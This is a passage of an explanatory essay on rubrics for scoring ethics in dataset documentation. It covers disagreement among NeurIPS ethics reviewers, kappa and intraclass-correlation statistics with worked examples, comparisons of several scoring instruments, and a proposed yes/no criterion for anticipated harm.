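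In a random sample of 300 of these statements, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 30% mentioned efficiency, 24% bias, 19% privacy and 10% the environment. Authors often treated efficiency as good in itself, without connecting it to any effect on society. Whether such a passage counts as a discussion of ethics depends on the reader's standard.

When the statement became optional in 2021, Liu and colleagues found one in only 33% of papers. In the 231 they read closely, 14% of authors warned of malicious users, 11% proposed a way to reduce harm, and five statements described a measure the authors had put in place.

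These studies record what people wrote under vague instructions, which may differ from what they believed. Ashurst and Nanayakkara both cite a small survey in which most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statement. Someone who wrote a two-word statement may have thought carefully and concluded that the work was harmless, or may have been rushing to meet a deadline.

### Expert reviewers also disagree

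Reviewers have more reason than authors to apply a consistent standard, but NeurIPS 2021 had trouble achieving one. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary reviewers, who could flag papers for ethics specialists to examine, flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference had recruited 105 specialists, and 202 papers each received reviews from two of them.

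Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report, the two specialists disagreed on about 26% of those papers when judging whether there was an ethical issue, and on about 35% when judging whether the authors had adequately acknowledged it. The second question, which produced more disagreement, is closer to what a documentation rubric measures.

The specialists' answers also seem inconsistent. In about 35% of the papers, both found no ethical issue, yet in 82%, at least one reported that the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue. On at least roughly a sixth of the papers, then, a specialist must have ticked both "no issue" and "failed to acknowledge the issue". These specialists may have found the form confusing, or thought that authors should discuss ethics even when nothing is wrong.

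The original flags were even less consistent. As part of a wider experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one match, so there was some agreement between the committees, but not much.

Different standards explain only part of the disagreement. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others missed problems that the organisers later found with a keyword search, such as papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organisers had also been unsure what belonged under ethics. Their form listed plagiarism as an example, and reviewers flagged 47 papers in that category, but the organisers later called the listing a mistake.

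NeurIPS (2023) published its code of ethics before the 2023 reviews, and the share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. The decline could reflect better papers, clearer rules or more tolerant reviewers.

### Ethics committees and a single protocol

Medical researchers have had similar trouble with ethics committees for decades. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), by Lee Green and colleagues, describes seeking approval for one observational study at 43 US Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quicker review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

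All of these sites worked under the same federal regulations, which match the level of review to the risk. People can accept that effort should depend on risk and still disagree about how risky a study is, so choosing a standard does not guarantee agreement. The comparison with dataset raters is imperfect, since each committee was responsible for its own site and may have had local rules to follow. But the committees' decisions ranged from exemption to rejection, which is as wide as the range for Stanford-ORB.

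### Recording the choice

A rubric designer can apply one standard, score several separately, or combine them in an explicit order.

A single standard suits a narrow decision. A data archive deciding whether it can lawfully and decently share patient records needs research ethics more than reflexivity. It should give the criterion a name such as "consent and privacy", because raters who see the word "ethicality" will consider other issues too. Readers of the results also need to know that the score does not measure the risk of misuse.

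Separate scores are better for a general audit like the one in Toronto. Ashurst and colleagues recommend distinguishing the protection of data subjects from the anticipation of later consequences, with a suitable mechanism for each, and the 2025 NeurIPS checklist largely makes this distinction. With separate scores, Stanford-ORB might receive "not applicable" for consent, some credit for discussing misuse, and none for reflexivity. Raters could still disagree about how much credit the deepfake warning deserved, but they would be scoring the same thing. The drawbacks are that raters would have more work and the rubric would have to allow "not applicable", which the Toronto toolkit rules out.

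If the audit must produce a single score or decision, the rubric must state the order in which raters apply the standards. Raters might first check consent and privacy in any dataset about people, then assign a risk level from a published list, and then judge whether the discussion of harm is sufficient for that level. The designer must also decide whether strength on one standard can make up for failure on another. Otherwise, one rater will let a thoughtful essay on the creators' assumptions compensate for missing consent, and another will not.

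Whichever option the designer chooses, the rubric should state it before anyone writes the score anchors. A few sentences are enough:

> This criterion covers the protection of people who appear in the data. A separate criterion covers later misuse. Datasets with no human data receive "not applicable". Where a score depends on a venue's checklist, the 2025 NeurIPS edition applies.

The designer should also explain the choice, so that an auditor with a different purpose can tell whether the scores are useful to them.

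## Measuring how far raters disagree on one criterion

Once a designer has chosen an ethical standard, a reliability statistic can help show whether raters apply it the same way. But a single figure for a whole rubric reveals little about agreement on one criterion. In their second paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues report a median reliability of 0.90 for the 30 datasets in the final round, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Each dataset's figure combines 18 elements, so the raters could have agreed on most of them and still disagreed on ethicality.

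### Percentage agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the number of matching pairs of scores divided by the total number of pairs. Two raters produce one pair for each dataset, and three raters produce three. If three raters score a dataset "none", "partial" and "none", agreement is therefore 33%. If they score it "full", "partial" and "none", agreement is 0%.

Percentage agreement works for a single criterion and is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two raters who gave "none" to every dataset without opening the documentation would agree 100% of the time. *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment*, a study of ergonomists who judged the risks of repetitive hand work, recommends presenting percentage agreement with a statistic that accounts for chance, such as kappa.

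### Cohen's kappa and rare scores

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the agreement expected if each rater gave each score as many times as they actually did but assigned the scores to datasets at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement.

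Suppose two raters score 30 datasets on excellence in ethicality, and neither awards a full score.

| | Rater B: none | Rater B: partial |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: none** | 24 | 2 |
| **Rater A: partial** | 3 | 1 |

Raters A and B agree on 25 of the 30 datasets, or 83%. Rater A scored 26 datasets "none" and Rater B scored 27 "none", so by chance both would score a dataset "none" 26/30 × 27/30 = 78% of the time. Both would score it "partial" 4/30 × 3/30 = 1.3% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, about 79.3%, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.793) / (1 − 0.793) = 0.19.

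Both figures are correct. The raters agree that most datasets deserve no credit, but they mostly disagree about which ones deserve some. Six datasets received a partial score from at least one rater, and only one of the six received it from both.

Statisticians call this the prevalence effect. When nearly every item belongs in one category, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements about the rare category are enough to bring kappa close to zero. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* reports that 58% of papers documented social concerns. If two raters used a more lenient criterion and each gave credit to that share of papers, chance agreement would be only 51%, and the same 83% agreement would produce a kappa of about 0.66.

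Raters would often agree on excellence in ethicality by chance, because few papers earned any credit for it. The finding that fewer than 20% of papers earned a full or partial score is based on 60 scores, two for each of the 30 datasets in the final round, so at most 11 scores gave any credit. Two raters who assigned that many credits at random would still agree on about 70% of the datasets.

An audit's overall finding may be more reliable than its scores for individual datasets. In the example above, Rater A gives credit to 13% of datasets and Rater B to 10%. An audit based on either rater would report that few datasets earn credit, but the two raters mostly give credit to different datasets.

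Some researchers adjust kappa for prevalence. *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* used a correction by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin when ratings fell mostly into one category, and another by Siegel and Castellan when raters used the categories at different rates. With two categories, the prevalence correction sets chance agreement at 50%, which raises kappa in the example from 0.19 to 0.67. The corrected figure is the 83% agreement on another scale, so a reader who saw only that figure would not learn that the raters disagreed about nearly every dataset that received credit.

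Cohen's kappa applies to two raters. The burnout study had four, so its researchers calculated kappa for every pair and averaged the results.

### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Weighted kappa gives more weight to scores that are further apart:

κw = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a disagreement between "none" and "partial" counts as 1, and a disagreement between "none" and "full" counts as 2. With quadratic weights, they count as 1 and 4.

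Weighting makes no difference in the table above, because the raters used only two neighbouring scores. Suppose Rater A had given "full" instead of "partial" to one of the three datasets that Rater B scored "none". The raters would be further apart, yet ordinary kappa would rise slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21, because the new score lowers the agreement expected by chance. Linear weighted kappa would fall to 0.17 and quadratic weighted kappa to 0.11.

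Weighted kappa suits a scale of full, partial and none, but is unnecessary for pass/fail scores. Auditors should choose the weights before they see the scores, because the choice can change the result.

### The intraclass correlation

Bhardwaj and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much the rated items differ with how much the raters disagree about them. It can handle three or more raters, but it requires numeric scores, usually with equal steps between them, such as 0 for none, 1 for partial and 2 for full. Equal steps are a strong assumption for ethicality because the rubric doesn't define what a partial score means.

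Suppose three raters score six elements of one dataset.

| Element | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Element 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Element 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Element 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Element 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethicality | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation has three steps.

1. **Find how much the elements differ.** The overall average is 1. The squared distances of the six row averages from it add up to 4. Multiplying by the three raters gives 12, and dividing by 5 (one less than the number of elements) gives a row mean square, MSR, of 2.4.
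2. **Find how much the raters differ.** The squared distances of the individual scores from their row averages add up to 2, all from ethicality. Differences in the raters' overall strictness account for 0.333 of this. Dividing the remaining 1.667 by 10, which is (6 − 1) × (3 − 1), gives an error mean square, MSE, of 0.167.
3. **Compare the two.** The version of the ICC that the Toronto team used in the first paper is (MSR − MSE) / MSR, which gives 0.93.

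The team would call 0.93 "excellent", although the raters gave ethicality every score on the scale. MSR was large because the raters agreed completely on the other five elements, whose scores ranged from none to full. If all three raters had given those five elements partial instead, they would have agreed just as often, but every row average would be 1 and MSR would be zero. The formula in step 3 would then have no answer, and a related version, described below, would give −0.5.

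An ICC for a dataset therefore mostly shows whether raters agree on which elements are well documented. To measure reliability on ethicality, an auditor has to rearrange the table so that each row is a dataset and every score is for ethicality. That calculation needs more than one dataset, so for a single case such as Stanford-ORB, the best summary is the three verdicts.

### Consistency and absolute agreement

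The ICC in the example measures consistency, which ignores differences in overall strictness. Suppose Rater A gives four datasets 2, 2, 1 and 1, and Rater B gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. Rater B is always one level lower, so the consistency ICC is 1, the maximum. An ICC for absolute agreement counts the difference in strictness as error and gives 0.40 for one rater's scores.

Consistency is enough if the audit only ranks datasets. Absolute agreement is better if the audit sets a pass mark or reports what share of papers earned credit, as the Toronto audit does, because a stricter rater would report a smaller share. The two versions happen to give the same answer in the six-element example.

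Researchers sometimes choose for other reasons. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)*, a study of diagnostic interviews with adolescents, used consistency because its data were mostly continuous. But continuous data don't by themselves justify that choice, because one interviewer can still score more strictly than another.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the ICC for their final round as "one-way mixed, consistent, average-measures", which is an odd combination.

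 A one-way ICC counts differences in strictness as error, so it is closer to a measure of absolute agreement.

### Single and average measures

Every ICC also comes in two sizes. The average-measures version, which gave 0.93 in the example, estimates the reliability of the average of all three raters' scores. The single-measure version estimates the reliability of one rater's scores:

ICC (single) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

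Here k is the number of raters. The example gives 2.233 / 2.733 = 0.82. The average-measures figure is higher because averaging the scores partly cancels out raters' individual quirks.

The single-measure ICC can be much lower than the average-measures ICC for the same scores. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers scored medical guidelines with a mean single-measure ICC of 0.73 and a mean average-measures ICC of 0.91. The researchers considered the average-measures ICC appropriate for their purpose but published both, with confidence intervals.

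Bhardwaj and colleagues published average-measures figures. In the first paper, these ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 for individual datasets, each scored by three raters. Under the formulas above, they correspond to single-measure values of about 0.21 to 0.73. The median of 0.90 in the final round, with two raters for each dataset, corresponds to a single-measure value of about 0.82.

The average-measure ICC is reasonable where the team averaged two raters' scores to calculate the percentage of standards each dataset met. But the team also proposes that NeurIPS create a dedicated role for reviewing dataset documentation. If one person filled that role for each paper, authors would need the single-measure ICC. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* used a single-measure ICC for absolute agreement, on the assumption that its experts represented a larger population of possible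 raters, which is largely true of conference reviewers too.

### What counts as "excellent"

The team's labels come from cut-offs that Domenic Cicchetti published in 1994 for psychological assessment instruments.

| ICC | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Poor |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | Fair |
| 0.60 to 0.74 | Good |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | Excellent |

These cut-offs are conventions, and other researchers use different ones. *Proficiency in identifying, managing and communicating medical errors* calls values from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good". The single-measure ICC of 0.73 for the medical guidelines would be "good" under Cicchetti's cut-offs, but the researchers called it "substantial".

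The labels also depend on which version of the ICC is reported. With three raters, an average-measures ICC of 0.75 is "excellent", but it corresponds to a single-measure ICC of 0.50, which is "fair". Ten raters with a "poor" single-measure ICC of 0.25 would have an "excellent" average-measures ICC of 0.77. An auditor who reports the average-measures ICC could therefore get a better label by adding raters, without making the criterion clearer.

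### Reliability by element

The first paper also reports ICCs for individual elements, based on the 20 datasets scored after the training round. The table below compares some of these ICCs with the number of datasets on which the team counted a disagreement. That count covers both levels of the rubric and includes each dataset only once.

| Element | ICC | Datasets with a counted disagreement, out of 20 |
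|---|---|---|
| Environmental footprint | Perfect at both levels | 0 |
| Context, purpose and motivation | Perfect at the minimum standard | 0 |
| Suitability | Perfect at the minimum standard | 0 |
| Data collection | Perfect at the minimum standard | 1 |
| Requirements | About 0 at both levels | 1 |
| Data processing | About 0 at the minimum standard | 3 |
| Reliability | Negative at the minimum standard | 6 |
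| Ethicality | Shown only in a chart | 7 |
| Authenticity | About 0 at the minimum standard | 13 |

Requirements and authenticity have about the same ICC at the minimum standard, but the raters disagreed about one dataset for requirements and 13 for authenticity. The prevalence effect probably explains the low ICC for requirements. If three raters score 20 datasets and give 59 passes and one fail, they agree on 19 datasets, but the ICC is exactly zero.

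When nearly every score is a pass, an ICC of zero doesn't show random agreement and a negative ICC doesn't show systematic disagreement, although Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret them that way. For example, if two raters each failed a different dataset and every other score was a pass, the ICC would be −0.08, even though nobody had disagreed systematically.

Some of the perfect agreement values may reflect a convention for reporting unanimous scores. When every rater gives every dataset the same score, both mean squares are zero and the formula is undefined. A perfect value assigned by convention would show that the raters agreed, but not that they could tell good documentation from bad.

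The count of disputed datasets is more useful for ethicality than the team's broader summaries. Raters disagreed about ethicality on seven datasets, which puts it near the middle of the 19 elements and well below authenticity and domain knowledge, at 12 each.

### How the team counted disagreements

These counts depend on what the team considered a disagreement. The first paper sorts three raters' scores into classes.

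| Pattern | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One rater differs at the minimum standard | Pass, pass, fail | Major |
| All three differ at the standard of excellence | Full, partial, none | Major |
| One rater differs at the standard of excellence | Full, none, full | Minor |
| One rater gives partial and the other two agree | Partial, none, none | No disagreement |

The Stanford-ORB verdicts therefore count as a major disagreement in the version given in the text, but as no disagreement in the version given in the table.

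The ICC ranks the same patterns differently. Replacing the ethicality scores in the six-element example, and leaving everything else alone, gives these results:

| Ethicality scores | Team's class | Average-measures ICC |
|---|---|---|
| None, partial, none | No disagreement | 0.98 |
| Full, partial, none | Major | 0.93 |
| Full, none, full | Minor | 0.91 |

The "minor" disagreement lowers the ICC more than the "major" one because the average squared distance between scores is larger when two raters give full and one gives none than when three raters are spread evenly over the scale. The team's classes depend mainly on how many different scores the raters gave, while the ICC depends mainly on how far apart the scores are. Either approach is defensible, but all three results count as "excellent", so the ICC would not reveal the problem.

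Ignoring a lone partial is harder to defend for ethicality. Few papers earn any ethicality credit, so a rater's main decision is often between partial credit and none. In the 30-dataset example, all five disagreements were between partial and none.

### Automatic "none" scores

Because a failed minimum standard brings an automatic "none" for excellence, six of FS-Mol's 19 excellence scores required no further judgment.

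Counting the excellence scores that failed datasets receive automatically can make agreement look higher than it is. Suppose two raters both fail the same 12 of 30 datasets on a criterion and pass the other 18. They give the same excellence score to nine of those 18, which is 50% agreement. If an auditor includes the 12 automatic scores, agreement rises to 21 out of 30, or 70%, though the raters made no additional decisions.

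The rule can also exaggerate disagreement. When the raters scored the Tufts brain dataset on interoperability, their disagreement about the minimum standard led to a second disagreement about the standard of excellence. In other cases the rule hides a difference, because a rater who fails a dataset and a rater who passes it but finds nothing excellent both record "none".

The effect is greatest for elements that nearly every dataset fails. In the final round, no dataset passed the minimum standard for context awareness or environmental footprint, so all the excellence scores for these elements were automatic. They are two of the four elements in the category that includes ethicality. High reliability for that category is therefore weak evidence that raters agreed about ethics.

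An auditor can avoid most of these problems by calculating agreement on excellence only for datasets that every rater passed, and reporting how many datasets that leaves. The auditor should separately report disagreements about whether a dataset met the minimum standard.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the table of raw verdicts, with one row per dataset and one column per rater. Readers can calculate any statistic from it, and they can see whether kappa is low because raters often disagree or because one score is rare.

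Auditors should also report agreement for each criterion. *Quality assessment of evidence-based clinical practice guidelines* did this when four raters scored guidelines for treating pregnant women with sickle cell disease. It gives percentage agreement for every item and also uses an ICC and weighted kappa.

Each figure needs a confidence interval, particularly when the sample is small. In the 30-dataset example, an approximate 95% interval for kappa runs from −0.28 to 0.67. The raters might be doing worse than chance or fairly well, and 30 datasets with so little credit can't settle which. An entry for that criterion could read:

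Two raters independently scored 30 datasets on ethicality, and both passed all 30 at the minimum standard. At the standard of excellence, both scored 24 datasets "none" and one "partial". Rater A alone gave "partial" to three others, and Rater B alone gave it to two. Agreement at this standard was 83% (95% interval 66% to 93%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.19 (−0.28 to 0.67).

If the auditor uses an ICC instead, the entry should specify whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and whether it applies to one rater or to the average of several. The entry should also state whether the raters gave their scores before or after discussing them.

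The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a scorecard for data collection that includes raters' agreement, the variability of their answers and an analysis of how many raters a study needs. When a score is rarely awarded, the number of datasets also matters. To test whether raters can recognise excellent ethics documentation, an auditor needs enough examples that might qualify, and may have to seek them out. Examples found this way should not be counted in any estimate of how common excellent documentation is, because the auditor chose them for being unusual.

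## Writing criteria and score levels that raters read alike

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because legislators decide in advance how fast is too fast. A law against driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a police officer or judge decides afterwards. Louis Kaplow used this example in a 1992 article and argued that the choice depends largely on the effort involved. Rules are harder to write than standards but easier to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same question will come up many times.

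For a few years in the 1990s, Montana used a standard instead of a numerical daytime speed limit for cars, requiring only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. An officer ticketed a man for driving at 85 miles per hour but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the provision down as too vague.

The data curation rubric has a rule at its lower level, where any discussion earns a pass, and a standard at its upper level, where documentation must go "beyond" the usual checklists. A rater who awards partial credit for ethicality is in much the same position as the Montana officer, because the criterion doesn't define what earns the next score up. If reviewers for the NeurIPS datasets track used this criterion, they would have to interpret "beyond" thousands of times a year.

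Rules can also give the wrong result in some cases. Under a 55-mph speed limit, a careful driver can be fined for speeding on an empty road, while a reckless driver can stay within the limit and still be going too fast for fog. Most of the design choices below make a criterion more like a rule, so they carry the same kind of risk.

### Four other instruments

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It has 100 yes/no indicators, each with a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The index covers companies rather than datasets, but some indicators concern ethics, such as how a company pays and protects the people who produce its training data.

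*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) divides the ethics and trustworthiness of datasets into 143 questions, most of which begin "Does the document mention". Nine are about consent, including whether it was voluntary and whether people could revoke it after data collection ended. Raters can answer "not applicable", "no", "yes", or "yes with evidence or justification". A "yes" means only that the documentation contains the information. Hutiri and colleagues leave any judgment of the dataset itself to an auditor.

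*Datasheets Aren't Enough* proposes DataRubrics, an instrument with ten dimensions of data quality and none for ethics. Its format is still relevant because raters must give a reason for every label and cite the place in the paper that supports it.

*Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (Greene, 2021) presents an earlier rubric for comparing companies that sell data labelling. For each of 15 areas, the rubric describes practices that Greene considers excellent, good, poor or unacceptable.

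| Instrument | Wording closest to ethics | Scoring | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation rubric, by Bhardwaj and colleagues | Goes "beyond requirements listed in ethics framings" | Pass or fail, then full, partial or none | Disagreement about ethicality on 7 of 20 datasets |
| TEDI, by Hutiri and colleagues | Whether the document mentions that consent is voluntary, and similar questions | Four answers, including "not applicable" | None in the main text |
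| DataRubrics, from *Datasheets Aren't Enough* | No ethics dimension | Labels, with a reason and a location | No kappa or ICC, but 26% of re-examined annotations were wrong |
| Annotation rubric, by Greene | How a company pays its annotators and obtains its data | Four levels | None |
| Transparency index, by Wan and colleagues | Whether a company discloses pay and protections for data workers, and similar questions | Yes or no | 89.4% |

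The agreement figure for the transparency index comes from two team members who independently scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 138. Some of that agreement is due to chance. The final scores averaged about 41 out of 100, but they had risen by almost ten points after companies responded to the first results, so the two scorers probably said "yes" about 31% of the time. Two people who said "yes" at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time, which puts Cohen's kappa at roughly 0.75. That is good agreement, but it is an overall figure for 100 indicators, some as simple as whether a company names its compute provider. The scorers may have agreed much less on the harder ones.

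### One overall judgement or several narrow questions

Teachers call a single overall mark holistic and a set of marks for separate qualities analytic. A holistic mark is quick, and it lets a rater consider how the parts of a discussion fit together. For example, a team that identifies a grave harm and does nothing about it may deserve less credit than one that finds only a small harm, and separate marks can miss this. But each rater decides how to weigh the parts. One may care most about consent and another about misuse, and neither preference is visible in the overall mark.

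Educational research mostly favours analytic scoring. In 2007 Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and combined with examples or rater training. In a 2018 study, Jonsson and Andreia Balan also found that Swedish teachers agreed more when grading analytically than when grading holistically.

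Even with rubrics, agreement in the 2007 review was modest. Raters usually gave exactly the same score between 55% and 75% of the time, and kappas ran from 0.20 to 0.63. Raters came within one level of each other more than 90% of the time, but on a scale of full, partial and none, two people choosing scores at random would do so 78% of the time.

Splitting a criterion into separate questions shows which ones raters disagree on, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on the total. If two raters agree on each of three questions 90% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all three only 73% of the time.

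Designers can lose this advantage when they combine the answers. Hutiri and colleagues reviewed 114 datasets that include human voices. They expected most of the documentation to cover little, so they sorted their 143 questions into 20 categories and gave credit for a category if any answer in it was "yes". A dataset with a "yes" to one of the nine consent questions got the same mark as one with a "yes" to all nine, and naming a licence was enough for the whole category of ownership, licensing and attribution. They call this the most optimistic reading of the documentation, but few datasets earned credit for consent or privacy.

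### Yes/no items or graded levels

A yes/no item has one boundary to define, and a three-level scale has two. Scales with fewer levels also produce more agreement by chance. Two people answering at random agree half the time with two options, a third of the time with three, and a quarter with four. Merging "partial" and "full" into "yes" can therefore raise measured agreement without improving anyone's judgement, and it removes the distinction between a passing mention and a serious discussion.

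*Datasheets Aren't Enough* criticises conference checklists for relying on "yes", "no" and "N/A". For example, a single answer can't describe a dataset that people labelled with help from a language model. DataRubrics lets raters apply several labels at once, which keeps each decision simple without ranking people and models by merit.

Graded levels work best when one thing increases from each level to the next. Greene's scale for annotators' pay shows what can go wrong:

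| Level | Practice |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Full-time salary with benefits |
| Good | Part-time hourly pay that covers training and breaks |
| Poor | Pay per annotation that amounts to a living wage |
| Unacceptable | Pay per annotation that amounts to less than a living wage |

These descriptions are concrete, and two raters with the same payroll records would probably choose the same level. But the scale combines the form of employment with the amount of pay, and only the lower two levels mention a living wage. A company that pays very little by the hour could score "good" while one that pays generously per annotation scores "poor". Two yes/no questions, one about hourly or salaried pay and one about a living wage, would avoid this.

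A practical compromise is to ask several yes/no questions and define the levels by how many answers are "yes". Raters then make only simple decisions, and the audit still has a graded result.

### Anchors that name observable content

Raters asked to judge whether documentation is "adequate", "thorough" or "meaningful" must reach a verdict without being told what evidence to look for. Revisions to the transparency index show how to replace such words. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues concede that some disclosures that earned points were not useful, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires companies to list the capabilities they specifically optimised in the later stages of training. The team also found that it had never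 clearly defined "reproducible", so it now requires companies to publish the code and prompts used in an evaluation.

Agreement between the scorers was 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024, when the team used the same 100 indicators both years. It rose to 89.4% in 2025, after a revision that left only nine indicators unchanged. Clearer wording may have helped, but the companies were also different, many of the new indicators covered new subjects, and the team had more experience, so the rise is only suggestive evidence that it did.

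Narrow questions can still contain vague adjectives. One TEDI question is whether the document mentions a "compelling justification" for the dataset's benefit. Raters can easily tell whether there is a justification, but they can disagree about whether it is compelling, a problem the other questions avoid.

Industrial psychologists have worked on anchors since the 1960s, when Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall developed what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales. In their 1963 study, head nurses wrote examples of good and bad nursing and assigned each to a quality such as conscientiousness. A second group of head nurses then sorted the examples without knowing these assignments. Smith and Kendall kept only the examples that both groups assigned to the same quality, and had nurses rate how desirable each behaviour was. The reliability of these ratings exceeded 0.97.

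That figure measures nurses' agreement about written examples, which is easier to reach than agreement about a colleague on the ward. In 1975 Donald Schwab, Herbert Heneman and Thomas DeCotiis reviewed research on real performance ratings and found little evidence that the new scales were more reliable than simpler ones. In 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr proposed a moratorium on research into rating formats because it had produced little improvement.

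The sorting step is still a quick way to test anchors for an ethics criterion. A designer could collect 20 short passages from real documentation, decide which score each should earn, and ask people who haven't seen those decisions to score the passages using only the draft criterion. If they consistently disagree with the designer about a passage, the wording needs work. This test can expose ambiguous anchors before anyone spends two hours on a dataset, but it can't prove that the anchors are right.

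### A baseline for "beyond"

A criterion that rewards documentation for exceeding a baseline has to specify that baseline. It can name a document and edition, such as the 2025 NeurIPS checklist. Raters can then compare the documentation with that text, but scores become hard to compare across years if a later audit adopts a new edition. Greene put a version number on the annotation rubric itself so that anyone reporting a score could state which wording was used.

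Another option is to describe the ordinary case directly in the criterion. For example, the designer might specify that a warning about malicious users earns no points unless it describes what those users might do. Raters then don't need to consult a second document, and the criterion wouldn't change when NeurIPS revises its checklist. But the designer must first read a good sample of documentation to learn what is ordinary.

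The simplest option is to drop "beyond" and list what excellent documentation contains. Creators can then earn full credit for doing what everyone else does. An auditor who wants to identify unusual documentation may dislike this, but can still find it afterwards by comparing scores.

### Low-risk and inapplicable cases

The Toronto toolkit doesn't allow "not applicable", so raters must give an ethics score even to a dataset of teapot photographs. TEDI and DataRubrics both allow that answer, but DataRubrics raters may use it only when no other label fits, and they must explain why.

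A "not applicable" option can distort percentage scores. Suppose two raters each answer "yes" to three of nine questions. One marks four of the others inapplicable and reports 60% (three of five), while the other marks none and reports 33% (three of nine). An auditor should therefore base the use of "not applicable" on a fact that raters can check, such as whether any people appear in the data, and publish how often raters used it.

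Wan and colleagues faced a related problem when companies lacked the information an indicator called for. For example, a company that rents computers may not know how much energy they used. The team now awards the point if the company discloses that it doesn't have the figure and names the business that does. The same approach suits claims of low risk. Dataset creators can earn credit for explaining why a question doesn't apply, but not for skipping it.

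Raters also need a rule for missing information. DataRubrics requires them to treat the people who check a dataset's quality as non-experts if the paper contains no information about their expertise. This assumption will sometimes be false, but every rater will make the same one.

### Presence or quality of discussion

Raters agree more easily on whether a dataset's creators discussed a harm than on how well they discussed it. But if a rubric scores only whether the harm was discussed, an empty sentence can count as much as a careful page. The quality of the discussion is closer to what most people want to know about ethics, but experts often disagree about it, as the ethics specialists at NeurIPS 2021 did.

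TEDI's fourth answer is a useful compromise. If the documentation mentions that consent was voluntary, the answer is "yes". If it also includes a sample of the message that participants received, the answer is "yes with evidence or justification". The rater only has to decide whether the message is there, not whether it was fair. Designers can treat other aspects of quality the same way by working out what a better discussion would contain and asking raters whether the documentation contains it.

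Raters cannot judge some qualities, such as whether an argument is honest, just by checking what the documentation contains. An auditor who needs to judge such a quality should give it its own score and expect raters to agree less on it.

### Quotations as evidence

Bhardwaj and colleagues require a comment that identifies the passage behind each score, and DataRubrics requires a location such as "Section 3.1". Having raters copy the sentence they relied on is better than either, because a section may run to several pages and two raters could cite it while relying on different parts. Copying also makes it harder to give credit for a general impression, because a rater who can't find a sentence to copy answers "no".

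Requiring evidence doesn't prevent all mistakes. For DataRubrics, one expert annotated each of 100 NeurIPS papers and a second checked the work. The team then re-examined 100 of the data points with help from a language model and found that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors confused human and machine annotation, and the team concluded that people often overlook fine details. Because the second expert corrected the first one's answers, the exercise doesn't measure how often two independent raters would have agreed.

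Raters can't support a "no" with a quotation, but they can list the documents they read and the words they searched for. This takes time, so a short criterion with quotations may be more realistic than a long one.

### A repaired ethicality criterion

The following untested example applies these choices to the excellence level of ethicality. It covers only anticipated harm and is meant for a rubric with a separate criterion for consent.

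To score anticipated harm in dataset documentation, raters answer three yes-or-no questions and copy the sentence that supports each yes. The harm can come from making, releasing or using the dataset, including use by other people. The first question is whether the documentation describes something bad that could happen; "misuse" or "negative impacts" alone is a no. The second is whether it identifies the people who would suffer that harm; "society", "users" or "the public" is a no. The third is whether it describes a step the creators took to reduce that harm, or a method they rejected because of it; advice to other people is a no. If the first answer is no, the other two are also no. Three yes answers earn a score of "full", one or two earn "partial", and zero earns "none". If the documentation describes no harm but claims that there is no risk, raters look for a reason based on the contents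 or likely uses of the data. If they find one, they record "no risk claimed, reason given" instead of a score; otherwise the score is "none". Raters do not judge whether the harm is likely, the response effective or the reason convincing.

Questions B and C depend on A because readers can't judge a response without knowing what it responds to. This will sometimes seem harsh. Creators who blurred every face without explaining why would score none, even though most readers could guess the reason. But the Toronto rules already forbid such guesses, and the creators could fix the documentation by adding one sentence that gives the reason.

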